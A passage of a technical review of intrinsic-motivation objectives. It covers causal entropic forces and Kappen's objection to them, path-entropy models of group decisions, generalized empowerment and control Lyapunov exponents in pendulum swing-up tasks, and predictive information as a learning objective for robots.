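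Wissner-Gross and Freer say that, to their knowledge, the last two results are the first in which a simple physical process completed standard animal cognition tests of this kind. They suggest that causal entropic forces could be the basis of a general, perhaps universal, model of adaptive behaviour.

The simulations support that claim less than their resemblance to animal behaviour suggests. The entropy covers every moving part of the system, so releasing a trapped object adds to the variety of futures, and the layout of the puzzles makes the "solution" a high-entropy state. The behaviour also appeared only when the force was strong compared with the energy needed to move the system, such as the energy of lifting the pole, and the horizon was longer than the system's natural time scale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle.

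Nothing in physics makes a disc obey this force either. Wissner-Gross and Freer imposed it, as the science writer Ball (2013) pointed out. They suggest that evolution might favour organisms that act this way, and that such organisms could estimate the force by sampling imagined futures from a learned model of their world.

### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, argues that the force is zero in every system of the kind Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated. The argument relies on only two properties of these systems, both of which Wissner-Gross and Freer assume in their derivation.

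One is that the system is a first-order Markov process, meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. The entropy of a path is then the sum of the entropies of its steps:

$$S(s_0)=h_0(s_0)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathbb E\,[\,h_t(S_t)\mid s_0\,]$$

Here h_t(s) is the uncertainty about the next state when the system is in state s at time t, and the average is over the states it might be in at that time.

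The other property is that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every state. In one dimension, with noise of variance ν, each step has entropy

$$h=\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\nu)$$

The system's own forces shift the centre of this bell curve but don't change its width, and the entropy depends only on the width. Each term in the sum therefore has the same value in every state, so a hanging pole and an upright pole have the same path entropy. Because the path entropy is the same everywhere, its gradient is zero, and so is the causal entropic force. This holds for any time step, however small, and for nonlinear as well as linear dynamics.

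Wissner-Gross and Freer's final formula leads to the same result. Equally strong kicks to the left and right are equally probable, and so are the series of later kicks that may follow them. The logarithm of a path's probability depends only on how strong the kicks were, so the two directions get equal weights and cancel, even though one kick leads into a corner and the other into open space.

Path entropy does vary from state to state when the noise varies. For example, suppose a particle in a corridor of five cells steps left or right at random, except that in an end cell it can only step inwards. A step has 0 bits of entropy from an end cell and 1 bit from any other cell. Over two steps, the path entropy is 1 bit from an end cell, 1.5 bits from the cell next to it and 2 bits from the middle. A causal entropic force would push this particle towards the middle, as in the box simulation. In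 that simulation, however, the random kicks were equally strong everywhere.

#### Continuous time

Treating time as continuous doesn't bring back a force either, because the total entropy is still the same in every state at each step size. The total also goes to minus infinity as the time step shrinks, since halving the step reduces the noise in each step, which lowers its entropy by half a bit, and doubles the number of steps.

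Kappen considers relative entropy as a replacement. It compares the probabilities of paths under the actual dynamics with those under some reference dynamics, and it stays finite. If the two have the same noise ν and their drifts (the non-random parts of the motion) differ by u, the relative entropy is

$$K(s_0)=\tfrac12\left\langle\int_0^T u^\top\nu^{-1}u\;dt\right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over paths. In control theory this is a familiar expression for the cost of steering a system with inputs u. It does depend on the starting state, so its gradient could supply a force. The result, though, depends on the reference. If the reference is the system's own dynamics, K is zero everywhere and there is no force. If it is pure noise, K generally varies from state to state. Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify a reference, so Kappen calls their description incomplete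 in continuous time.

#### Walls and hidden variables

Walls could make path entropy depend on position. If a wall absorbed the particle, paths that hit it would end, so the particle would have less varied futures near the wall. The behaviour would then come entirely from the walls. Kappen notes, however, that all the examples specify elastic collisions. An elastic collision turns a path into its mirror image, which leaves the entropy unchanged.

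This last step requires different kicks to produce different recorded paths, a condition Kappen does not spell out. Suppose a particle is touching a wall and its path records only its position at each time step. A kick into the wall and an equally strong kick away from it may then leave the particle in the same place. The direction of the kick is lost, so the next position has 1 bit less entropy than it would in open space. If the path also records momentum, the two cases generally remain distinct and nothing is lost. Wissner-Gross and Freer define their paths through both position and momentum, so Kappen's argument applies to their definition. A simulation that tracked only positions could still produce a real force away from walls.

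Kappen makes a similar concession for systems with hidden variables, where the observed parts need not form a first-order Markov process and the sum of one-step entropies no longer applies. He says this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle in the box or the pole. Even for the puzzles, it is a weak defence of the original paper, which measures path diversity over all the system's degrees of freedom and never mentions that some must be hidden.

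### Replies and repairs

Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply. In the earlier *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) raises only a question of priority, claiming to have derived similar relations between force and entropy in 2004, in a simpler model.

If Kappen is right about the formula, the simulated discs and carts must have moved for some other reason. The likeliest place to look is the method for estimating path probabilities from a limited number of sampled futures. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2019), in *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents*, derive the same force law and describe their method in detail. Each simulated agent samples random walks from its present position, and the walks bounce elastically off other agents. To each walk the method assigns a volume Ω, the mean squared distance of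 the walk's points from their average position, and it treats walks with a large volume as improbable. The force is proportional to the average of

$$f\,\ln\frac{\Omega}{\langle\Omega\rangle}$$

where f is the first kick of the walk. Kicks that begin spacious walks now outweigh kicks that begin cramped ones, so the agent moves into open space even if the noise is the same everywhere.

This is a sensible rule, but it no longer follows the gradient of the path entropy in the definition. The probability of a walk under the noise depends on the strength of its kicks, whereas Ω depends on the walk's shape. The method measures roughly how much room the agent has. Hornischer and colleagues present the rule as an estimate of the original force and do not discuss Kappen's argument. One unofficial attempt to re-create the particle in the box, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Entropic Forces*, does not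 reliably reproduce the result, although the code could be at fault.

### Variety and control

Path entropy and empowerment both reward an agent for having many possible futures, but path entropy also counts variety that the agent does not cause. If an agent chooses its actions A at random according to some fixed rule, the entropy of its path X splits into two parts:

$$H(X\mid s)=I(A;X\mid s)+H(X\mid A,s)$$

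Mutual information counts only the variety that the actions explain. For the agent whose two actions each fail 10% of the time, the one-step path entropy is 1 bit and empowerment is 0.53 bits. If the actions failed half the time, the path entropy would still be 1 bit, but empowerment would be zero. An agent that seeks path entropy may therefore stay in a room where random events move it around and its actions have no effect.

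Noise has opposite effects on the causal entropic force and empowerment. Without noise the causal entropic force vanishes, because the reservoir is the only source of randomness in the futures used to calculate it. Empowerment's variety comes from the different actions an agent could take, so empowerment is clearest without noise.

Path entropy also counts routes, while empowerment counts only distinguishable results. On the endless grid with five actions, an agent that acts uniformly at random for five steps has a path entropy of 11.6 bits, but its five-step empowerment is only 5.93 bits because many routes end in the same cell. Empowerment can also be larger than path entropy. In a corner of the walled grid, the one-step path entropy under random action is 1.37 bits, while empowerment is 1.58 bits because it uses the best mixture of actions.

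In a world with discrete states, path entropy is an upper bound on empowerment if the agent chooses its actions with the probabilities that achieve the channel capacity. This bound doesn't apply to causal path entropy, which uses whatever noise the reservoir supplies, so the two quantities have only their general form in common. Kappen's result doesn't carry over to empowerment either, because in a nonlinear system with uniform noise, empowerment can vary from state to state while path entropy stays constant, as it did for Chung and colleagues' hopper.

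Two later proposals change where the variety in possible futures comes from. One is a "kicked" variant of the causal entropic force, which Tiomkin and colleagues fit into their general formula. The other is the maximum occupancy principle, in which the variety comes from the agent's own policy.

### An application to groups

Mann and Garnett (2015), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, use path entropy to predict how groups of animals or people make decisions. They assume that all available future paths are equally likely, so an option is more likely to be chosen if it leads to more of them. Kappen's objection doesn't apply here because the number of choices varies from place to place. Mann and Garnett treat the principle as a statement of an observer's ignorance and see no clear reason why an individual animal would want more entropy.

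In Mann and Garnett's introductory example, eight agents choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to only one, and either door may be the one with four. For each of these two cases, Mann and Garnett assign every agent at random to one of the five final options, so on average four-fifths of the agents choose the door with four. They then average over the two cases. All eight agents choose the same door 17% of the time, compared with 0.8% if each had tossed a coin.

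Mann and Garnett conclude that staying together maximises the group's path entropy, but this depends on what the agents know. Suppose each agent picks evenly among the options behind its door. If the agents can't tell the doors apart, the joint entropy of their paths is 16 bits when they choose doors by coin toss and about 14.7 bits when they follow the cohesive rule. If they know which door is better, they can reach the maximum of 18.6 bits by choosing it four-fifths of the time. An observer who can't tell the doors apart should therefore expect cohesion from agents who can, but it isn't the best rule for uninformed agents.

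The full model replaces the doors with branching trees, in which every choice leads to a random number of further choices. For tall trees that don't die out, the share of all futures that lies behind one of two options is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If n_A agents have already chosen option A and n_B have chosen B, the next agent then chooses A with probability

$$\frac{n_A+1}{n_A+n_B+2}$$

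For instance, if five have chosen A and two have chosen B, the probability is 6/9, or 67%. Mann and Garnett identify this as a form of Weber's law, in which responses depend on proportions rather than absolute differences. Experiments have found similar rules in insects, fish and humans.

An adjustable parameter, α, gives the probability that a whole tree dies out. As α approaches 1, the first agent's choice determines everyone's. The group then avoids hidden threats much as in an earlier model of fish shoals, in which every fish escapes if any one of them spots the danger. In that model, if each agent has a 10% chance of noticing a threat, a lone agent avoids it 55% of the time and members of a group of eight avoid it 78% of the time.

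The agreement with experiments is weak evidence for path entropy. Mann and Garnett acknowledge that data supporting Weber's law would support their model equally, and the same data would support any other model that yields the law. Some studies find sharper, nonlinear responses to the choices of others, but Mann and Garnett suggest these could come from many small proportional responses added together. The model also does not account for groups whose members want different things.

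Orderly group patterns don't require agents that look ahead, either. Hornischer and colleagues' agents formed chains, then labyrinths and then cells as their sampled walks grew longer. But Andrecut (2025), in *Entropically Driven Agents*, simulated agents that wander at random on a square lattice and stop while they touch at least two others, and these also gathered into long chains. A connected cluster spanned the lattice once agents filled about 46% of the sites, compared with 59% for agents placed at random that never moved.

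## Empowerment as sensitivity to action: one formula with several special cases

Causal path entropy measures all the variety in a system's future, while empowerment measures only the part that the agent's actions cause. Tiomkin and colleagues argue that path entropy, when restricted to that part, measures how strongly a system's future responds to small actions taken now. They argue that empowerment and a restricted form of the Lyapunov exponents from chaos theory (the growth rates of small disturbances) also measure this sensitivity.

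### Three settings

Ordinary empowerment has one setting, the horizon. The agent acts at every step until then, and only the state at the end counts. Generalized empowerment has three settings. The agent acts for Tₐ steps, a gap of Δ steps follows, and observation then runs until step Tₑ:

$$\mathcal E_{T_a,\Delta,T_e}(s)=\max_{p(a_0,\dots,a_{T_a-1})} I(A_0,\dots,A_{T_a-1};\;S_{T_a+\Delta},\dots,S_{T_e}\mid S_0=s)$$

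The message received is now a sequence of one or more states. If the agent acts throughout (Tₐ = Tₑ = T) and there is no gap, only the last state is left to observe, and the formula becomes ordinary empowerment for an agent that sees its full state. This special case is exact in any system.

Tiomkin and colleagues consider two other choices, both with a single action. In the "kicked" version, the agent acts once and then observes the whole path up to step T. In the Lyapunov version, it acts once and observes only the state at step T.

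### The linear-response matrix

Calculating empowerment exactly becomes exponentially more expensive as the horizon grows. To avoid this, Tiomkin and colleagues assume that the actions and the random disturbances are small. They first follow the system as it would move with no actions and no noise. They then work out how far each later state would shift per unit of each earlier action. For an action at step i and a state at a later step j, the shift is

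$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial a_i}=J_{j-1}\cdots J_{i+1}\,g_i$$

Here g_i is the immediate effect of the action, and each Jacobian J (a matrix of derivatives) carries the resulting deviation forward by one step. The Jacobians depend on the uncontrolled trajectory, so the result can differ between starting states. In a linear system every J equals M and every g equals B, so the result doesn't depend on the starting state.

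The linear-response matrix collects all these shifts in one grid. For the frictionless cart over two steps, with each entry giving the change in position and velocity, it is:

| | Push a₀ | Push a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| State s₁ | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| State s₂ | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The bottom row shows how the final state responds to every push. This is the input-to-state matrix F behind ordinary empowerment. The left column shows how the whole path responds to the first push, which gives the kicked version. The bottom-left cell, where the row and the column cross, gives the Lyapunov version. (Tiomkin and colleagues run time in the opposite direction, so this cell is at the top right of their matrix.)

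Each block is a linear channel with Gaussian noise, so water-filling gives its capacity. With noise of variance 1 on every observed number, the cart's values over two steps are:

| Version | Agent acts for | Gap | Observes | P = 1 | P = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | T steps | none | final state | 0.93 bits | 2.70 bits |
| Kicked | 1 step | none | every state | 1.00 bits | 2.48 bits |
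| Lyapunov | 1 step | T − 1 steps | final state | 0.79 bits | 2.20 bits |

The Lyapunov version can never exceed the other two at the same power, because its block is part of both of theirs. Either ordinary or kicked empowerment can be larger, depending on the power. The kicked agent has the advantage at low power because it reads the effect of its push twice, while the ordinary agent has it at high power because its two pushes let it control position and velocity separately.

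#### A missing square

The capacity formula in Tiomkin and colleagues' paper multiplies each share of the power by a singular value of the response matrix, but the standard result uses the square of the singular value. The slip is in both the 2022 preprint and the 2024 published version. The later multi-agent paper by three of the four researchers gives the capacity as a log-determinant, which implies the squares.

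The error can change which state an agent prefers. For example, if P = 1 and the singular values are 2 and 0 in one state and 1.5 and 1.5 in another, the correct values are 1.16 and 1.09 bits, so the first state is better. The printed formula gives 0.79 and 0.81, which makes the second state appear better. If there is only one push and one motor, the matrix has a single singular value, and squaring it never changes the ranking. For a pendulum with one motor, the kicked and Lyapunov versions would therefore lead to the same actions with or without the square, but ordinary empowerment might lead to different ones.

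### Controlled Lyapunov exponents

A Lyapunov exponent λ describes a small disturbance that grows on average like e^{λt}. A positive exponent means that nearby trajectories separate exponentially fast. The usual exponents allow a disturbance in any direction, whereas an agent can push only in the directions its motors permit. Tiomkin and colleagues define control Lyapunov exponents by tracking only the disturbances that an action can cause. If D is the response of the state at step T to the action at step 0, the exponents are the logarithms of the eigenvalues of

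$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\left(DD^\top\right)^{1/(2T)}$$

Tiomkin and colleagues write the power as 1/T, which doubles every exponent but does not affect comparisons between states. Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, use the usual 1/(2T). If an action can push in every direction, the definition reduces to the ordinary Lyapunov exponents.

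The link to empowerment holds in the limit of a long horizon, where the capacity of the bottom-left cell grows by λ/ln 2 bits per unit of time for a push whose effect grows exponentially at rate λ. For an upright pendulum one metre long, λ is 3.13 per second in the linear approximation, so the capacity grows by about 4.5 bits per second. If the effect grows more slowly than exponentially, the exponent is zero, even though the capacity may keep rising. This happens with the frictionless cart, where a push shifts the position by an amount that increases steadily with time.

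The limit is also a poor guide for the pendulum itself. An undamped pendulum that nobody pushes repeats the same motion forever from almost any starting state, and neighbouring motions separate only linearly with time. Its long-run exponents are therefore zero almost everywhere, which would leave an agent with no gradient to follow. In their experiments, Tiomkin and colleagues instead used the growth over half a second, which does vary from state to state.

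### What the kicked version leaves out

The kicked version replaces the path entropy in Wissner-Gross and Freer's force with the mutual information between one chosen push and the path that follows. This keeps the part of the path entropy that the push explains and discards the part that remains once the push is known. Tiomkin and colleagues write that maximising the kicked quantity means maximising susceptibility to actions, not the entropy of trajectories.

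The kicked version is thus a special case of generalized empowerment but not of causal entropic forcing. Kappen's objection to the original force doesn't apply to the kicked version, because the response to a push can vary between states even if the noise is the same in all of them. So an agent's success at swinging up a pendulum with the kicked rule is not evidence that the original force would also swing it up.

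The unification is also narrower than Tiomkin and colleagues claim in their abstract, where they say their approach generalises previous attempts to formalise intrinsic motivation. The input is the agent's own action in every setting, so none of them gives predictive information, whose input is past observations. They also lack the preferences that expected free energy needs.

### Swinging up pendulums

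*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an earlier controller that used empowerment to swing up a pendulum, but the method handled only a few fixed force levels. Salge and colleagues used a Gaussian approximation and found that empowerment did not rise steadily during the swing. Because the pendulum could not stay where it was, it passed through states with lower empowerment and got past local peaks where a greedy agent might otherwise have stopped.

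Tiomkin and colleagues' pendulum has a mass of 1 kg on a rod 1 m long, and its motor can apply at most 1 Nm of torque. Gravity exerts up to 9.8 Nm, so a steady push from the motor would lift the pendulum less than 6° from its hanging position. Raising it to the top takes 19.6 joules, and the motor supplies at most one joule per radian, so the pendulum has to swing back and forth through a total of more than three full turns.

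The agent gets no reward for being upright. At each moment it calculates generalized empowerment over a 0.5-second horizon, divided into one-millisecond steps, and chooses the torque that leads to the highest value at the next moment.

All three versions worked. The agent pushed as hard as it could until the pendulum had enough energy to reach the top. This took about 13 seconds with ordinary empowerment and about 10 seconds with either the Lyapunov or the kicked version. The agent then held the pendulum upright with very small torques. Tiomkin and colleagues note that the maps of generalized empowerment resemble the value function that optimal control would produce from a reward for standing upright. When they repeatedly halved the time step for three sample states, the estimates of ordinary empowerment converged.

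A pendulum has higher empowerment upright than hanging because gravity amplifies a push at the top and counteracts it at the bottom. If a push changes the pendulum's speed by 0.1 radians per second, then half a second later an upright pendulum differs from an unpushed one by 0.073 radians in angle and 0.25 radians per second in speed. A hanging pendulum differs by 0.032 radians in angle and hardly at all in speed, because half a second is about a quarter of its natural period.

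The upright position is the most sensitive by any of these measures, which explains why the three versions agree but also makes the pendulum a weak test of the differences between them. The three-second difference between the versions comes from one set of parameters and doesn't show that one is generally faster.

The next system was a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between the two links and a torque limit of 1 in the same units. In a 30-second run, both links went from hanging to upright. Tiomkin and colleagues found this surprising, since a motor at the middle joint cannot move the system in every direction at will. In the last test, the agent had to balance a 1 kg pole hinged to a 10 kg cart, and could push only the cart, with a force of at most 1 N. The pole went from hanging to upright within a 20-second run.

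#### Later tests of the same method

Shah and Tiomkin ran the 2024 method on similar systems and scored the average height of the tip over the last tenth of each run, from 0 for hanging to 1 for upright. Empowerment scored 0.9996 on the cart and pole. It scored only 0.54 on a double pendulum, which it partly raised but did not stabilise upright. The double pendulum's motor was at the base this time, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier one, but it suggests that the earlier success depended on the set-up. On a triple pendulum with a motor at every joint, empowerment scored 0.34.

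Shah and Tiomkin's own objective, controllable information production, scored above 0.99 on all three. It is the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents along a planned trajectory when disturbances are not corrected. They prefer it partly because mutual-information objectives require a designer to pick the variables, as with the three settings of generalized empowerment. But their formula uses only how the state responds to disturbances of the state and omits how it responds to actions. A chaotic region that the motors could not influence would score highly, although its empowerment would be zero.

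The comparison also mixes the objective with the method of pursuing it. Controllable information production used a planner that searched whole sequences of actions, while empowerment used only a greedy controller. Results from Chung and colleagues suggest that this difference matters. Their planner righted a simulated hopper, but on the same hopper the greedy controller's empowerment fluctuated wildly and fell to a low value.

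### Small actions, known dynamics and noisy observation

The approximation is accurate only when actions are weak and disturbances are small. Tiomkin and colleagues argue that weak control is the interesting case, since a strong motor could simply force the pendulum up. But the linearisation follows the path the system would take with no action, so it can miss options that become available only after a large movement.

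The method also requires knowledge of how the system responds near its current state. In the experiments, the controller had the exact equations of motion. Tiomkin and colleagues suggest estimating the local response from data, perhaps with neural networks, but they did not test this. They doubt that greedy empowerment could control a humanoid robot, and they note that the method leads an agent only to a few very sensitive states. To address these limits, they propose combining it with goals and learning.

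The method also needs noise on the observations, which keeps the capacity finite, as in a linear system. The strength of this noise determines how finely the agent can tell outcomes apart and how much a difference in angle counts relative to a difference in speed. If the noise on both has variance 1, measuring the angle in degrees instead of radians changes the empowerment of every state and can change which state has the most.

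The kind of noise matters even more. Tiomkin and colleagues' equations include both random torques and observation noise, but their capacity formula omits the build-up of the random torques. With noise only in the pushes and perfect observation, the Gramian cancels out of a linear system's empowerment. The same algebra applies to the linearised pendulum, because the random torque enters where the motor's torque does. Gravity would amplify both equally, so ordinary empowerment would be the same at the top as at the bottom. The upright position's higher empowerment therefore depends on observation noise being the agent's main limitation.

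### Several agents at once

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats other agents' actions as noise on each agent's channel, because they add variety that the agent does not cause. Each agent repeatedly redoes its water-filling given the others' current choices until none can gain by changing only its own, reaching a Nash equilibrium.

In one experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. Each agent controlled one pendulum and sensed only that pendulum's angle. If one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to stand upright and hold the other down. With similar motors, both pendulums could end upright, although each agent usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent would. When one agent maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other's pendulum reached the top with motors that would otherwise have been too weak.

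The second experiment used a simulated flock of 125 agents that tend to align with their neighbours. With only this tendency, they soon all moved the same way, and their average empowerment fell. When each agent also steered to maximise its own empowerment over its heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. An earlier model by Charlesworth and Turner, in which agents maximise the number of distinct views they could reach, produced a cohesive, aligned flock. The 2026 paper attributes much of the contrast to what the agents sense, so closely related measures of future options can organise a group in opposite ways.

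## Predictive information: a sensor stream that is varied and predictable

Predictive information is the mutual information between the past and the future of an agent's sensor stream. It falls outside Tiomkin and colleagues' general formula, and actions affect it only by changing what the agent senses. Roboticists have used it as an objective to make robots move in varied but regular ways. Empowerment is an upper bound on the one-step version of predictive information if the world does nothing on its own, but the bound can fail if the world also changes without the agent acting.

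### A property of any data stream

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, defined predictive information for data streams in general, with no agent involved. Let H_n be the entropy of n successive readings from a stream whose statistics don't change over time. A stretch of m readings and the next n readings then share

$$I_{\text{pred}}(m,n)=H_m+H_n-H_{m+n}$$

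A sensor stuck at one value has zero entropy and therefore zero predictive information. Tosses of a fair coin have H_n = n bits, so the terms cancel and the predictive information is again zero. A clock whose hand moves through 16 positions, one per reading, has 4 bits of entropy in its first reading, and later readings add none because the first determines them. H_n is thus 4 bits for every n, and the predictive information is 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 bits. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) states more generally that predictive information is zero under both complete order and complete randomness.

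The entropy of a long stream usually grows in proportion to its length. The proportional part cancels in the formula, and predictive information is what remains. Bialek and colleagues found that predictive information can change in three ways as the stretch of past data gets longer, and they illustrated these with simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. With one fixed coupling between neighbouring spins, only the last spin helps to predict the next, and predictive information stays finite. When they drew a new coupling every 400,000 spins, a longer stretch gave a better estimate of the current coupling, and predictive information grew logarithmically. In this case, each doubling of the data adds half a bit for every parameter of the underlying model. With random couplings over long distances, there was always more to learn, and predictive information grew as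 a power of the length.

They care about predictive information because acting takes time. Sensory data can guide an action only if they carry information about the moment when the action takes effect, so "nonpredictive information is useless to the organism". This is a good argument for keeping the predictive part of a given stream and discarding the rest. It doesn't justify the roboticists' further step, that an organism should act to make its stream more predictive.

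### One step ahead, as an objective for robots

A robot cannot sample its entire past and future, so roboticists use the mutual information between successive readings:

$$I(O_t;O_{t+1})=H(O_{t+1})-H(O_{t+1}\mid O_t)$$

Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, call the first term of predictive information diversity. It is largest when the robot gets every possible reading equally often. They call the subtracted term compliance, because keeping it small means acting in ways whose results the robot's body and surroundings make predictable. A robot that stands still has no diversity. When a robot thrashes at random, the subtracted term cancels most of its diversity.

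For a stream with steady statistics, the one-step value never exceeds the full predictive information and may be far lower. Suppose a robot endlessly repeats a random sequence of ten left or right moves, unknown to an observer. The last move alone does not help the observer guess the next, so the one-step value is zero. The observer can learn the whole sequence from a long enough past, so the full value is 10 bits.

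In 2008 Nihat Ay, Ralf Der and several colleagues derived a learning rule that increases one-step predictive information in a robot, assuming that its sensors follow a deterministic model plus Gaussian noise. That year Der and Ay also took part in an experiment with a chain of five two-wheeled robots. Martius, Der and Ay (2013) recall in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* that predictive information, measured from a single wheel's readings, peaked when the robots cooperated well enough for the whole chain to move around.

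#### Coordination with less control

Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009), in *Higher coordination with less control*, dropped the assumptions about the model and let the robots learn one from experience. They simulated chains of one, three and five robots, each 10 cm wide and hinged to its neighbours, in an empty arena of 8 by 8 metres. In one design each robot had a single controller for both wheels, and in the other each wheel had its own. A controller could only read the current speed of the wheels it controlled and request a new one, and it could not communicate with other controllers. Every run lasted a million updates, or more than a day of simulated time.

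The learning rule increased predictive information in all six set-ups. To compare them, Zahedi and colleagues recalculated it per robot from the recorded wheel speeds:

| Robots in chain | One controller per robot | One controller per wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 bits | 4.01 bits |
| 3 | 1.59 bits | 2.25 bits |
| 5 | 1.70 bits | 2.39 bits |

The measure of coordination was how widely the middle robot roamed, since a chain can't travel far unless most of its wheels turn the same way. Robots with one controller per wheel explored better than robots with one controller for both wheels. The five-robot chain with ten controllers explored fastest, followed by the three-robot chain with six.

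Across different bodies, however, predictive information was a poor guide to exploration. The single robot with two controllers had by far the highest value but took much longer than the chains to cover the arena. In the chain of three, each wheel controller at full speed kept its direction with a probability of about 0.6. About four controllers had to switch together to turn the chain around, and the probability of that is about 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. The chain thus kept its direction as much because of its hinges as because of what the controllers had learned.

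The weaker results with one controller per robot are odd, because such a controller can do everything that two separate ones can. Zahedi and colleagues built one from the two best wheel controllers and let it learn for another million updates. Its policy hardly changed, and its predictive information stayed near the maximum. A single controller could therefore have used the better policy, but the learning process had settled on a worse one. They suggest that separate controllers rule out many of the poor solutions, but they didn't prove this. Their learning rule also ignores how changing the policy alters how often each reading occurs, so it only approximates the true gradient.

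The value of predictive information depends on how finely the designer divides the sensor range. Zahedi and colleagues used four speed bins per wheel, and using more than eight led to less coordination. This fits Shah and Tiomkin's complaint that information-based objectives depend on variables chosen by a designer.

### A version for behaviour that keeps changing

One-step predictive information is an average over everything the robot does in the long run. A robot that keeps developing new behaviour has no settled long run, so Martius, Der and Ay introduced time-local predictive information. It fixes the reading τ steps ago and asks how much the previous reading tells about the present one within that window:

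$$I(O_t;O_{t-1}\mid O_{t-\tau}=o)$$

If the prediction errors are small and Gaussian, this is half the logarithm of a ratio of determinants. The numerator is the determinant of the covariance of the errors as they have built up over the window, and the denominator is the same for the errors of a single step. With one sensor and a window of two steps, it reduces to

$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+L^2)$$

where L is the factor by which a small deviation grows or shrinks in one step. This has the same form as the empowerment of a linear system with gain L² and one unit of power. The signal, though, is a random disturbance instead of an action, and L includes whatever the world does to deviations by itself. Increasing the quantity makes the robot's behaviour less stable.

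#### The learning rule at work

The simplest example is a single neuron that reads o, outputs the action a = tanh(Co + h), and receives a as its next reading, plus noise. Following the gradient gives

$$\Delta C=\varepsilon\gamma\left(\frac1{2C}-a\,o\right),\qquad \Delta h=-\varepsilon\gamma\,a,\qquad \gamma=\frac{2L^2}{1+L^2}$$

where ε is the learning rate. The term 1/(2C) strengthens the feedback. The term −ao weakens it when output and input are both large and have the same sign, which stops the neuron from getting stuck at its maximum output. The bias h always moves against the current output.

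In the simulation of Martius and colleagues, C settled at an average of about 1.2. With C = 1.2 and h = 0, the neuron has two resting points, at readings of about +0.66 and −0.66, where the time-local predictive information is 0.27 bits. If the neuron rests at the positive point and h falls slowly, that point becomes less stable and the predictive information rises, reaching 0.50 bits when h is about −0.056. The resting point then vanishes, the reading jumps to about −0.73 and the predictive information drops to 0.19 bits. After that, h rises and the same sequence happens in the opposite direction, so the neuron never settles at a maximum. Martius and colleagues call this process exploration dynamics because, in their view, nothing is learnt.

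Martius and colleagues then applied the rule to a flexible ring-shaped robot with 18 joints, each controlled by its own neuron. With C fixed and h at zero, no setting produced substantial locomotion. When h could change fast enough, the ring rolled across the floor, climbed over obstacles and reversed direction at walls. It stopped when they set the learning rate to zero and started again when they restored it.

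A simulated humanoid with 17 joints had a single controller for all of them and sensed only its joint angles. It started from three slightly different poses in each of four situations: on flat ground, hanging from an elastic rope, holding a high bar and stuck in a narrow pit. After 40 simulated minutes per run, the controllers' parameters clustered by situation rather than by starting pose, and those from the pit were the most distinct. Martius and colleagues also found that a few dimensions captured 95% of the variation in joint angles over short stretches of movement, while longer stretches needed more. This suggests that the robot moved through a series of simple patterns.

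These experiments show that the rule produces varied movement that depends on the body. They are weaker evidence that predictive information is responsible, because Martius and colleagues did not compare it with another objective. They used the shortest possible window and a single noise sample per update, and they call the result a rough approximation of the original measure. With one neuron, the rule also matches one that Der had already derived from a different principle, apart from a factor that only changes its speed.

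Later work applied the idea to human–robot interaction. *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) used predictive information to generate a robot's behaviour and studied how participants perceived it. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) continued this line of research.

### Adding predictive information to a reward

Predictive information might help a robot learn a task if it makes the robot explore the regularities of its body. Zahedi, Martius and Ay tested this by adding predictive information as a small bonus to an ordinary reward, and compared it with a bonus for the entropy of the sensor readings alone.

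The first task was to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it. Reward was available only while the pole was within 5° of upright. Zahedi, Martius and Ay ran each setting 100 times, with bonuses of up to 5% of the largest possible reward. The predictive information bonus sped up learning in the first 4,000 of 10,000 updates. After that, the advantage mostly disappeared, and the largest bonus did worse than no bonus. The differences were not statistically significant. In the controller they discuss in detail, an entropy bonus of any size improved both the speed of learning and the final result.

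On the second task, a six-legged robot with a well-designed controller learned to walk on flat ground. Neither bonus made a noticeable difference over 100 runs.

The third task was hard on purpose. A six-legged robot with a generic controller of 156 parameters had to climb out of a walled arena and received no reward until it was outside. With a bonus of 1%, it needed far fewer updates to escape reliably:

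| Wall height | No bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 500 updates | 250 updates |
| 0.1 m | 1,100 updates | 350 updates |
| 0.2 m | 5,000 updates | 1,000 updates |

Final performance with a bonus was equal to or worse than without one in every case. Predictive information was not significantly better than entropy, probably because the reward was so rare that any push towards varied movement helped the robot find it by chance. In the cart-pole task, rewarding predictability did not help because the simulated system was already deterministic. Zahedi, Martius and Ay speculate that subtracting the unpredictable part merely weakened exploration.

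They conclude that adding one-step predictive information to a reward in this way is not generally a good idea, and suggest reducing the bonus over time. Their results cover only one learning method and a simple sum of reward and bonus, so other combinations could work better. They cite an earlier study by Prokopenko and colleagues, in which a snake-like robot evolved more robust locomotion when predictive information was part of its fitness score.

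### When empowerment is an upper bound

An exact relation between one-step predictive information and empowerment exists when the present observation affects the next one only through the action, and the next observation depends on nothing but the action and fresh noise. The influence then runs along a single chain:

$$O_t\to A_t\to O_{t+1}$$

The data-processing inequality holds that no step in such a chain can add information about where it began. The next observation therefore cannot share more information with the present observation than with the action. The information from action to result cannot exceed the capacity, so

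$$I(O_t;O_{t+1})\;\le\;I(A_t;O_{t+1})\;\le\;\max_{p(a)}I(A_t;O_{t+1})$$

The right-hand side is one-step empowerment, which is the same in every state under this condition. Martius and colleagues' single neuron satisfies the condition because its next reading is its action plus noise.

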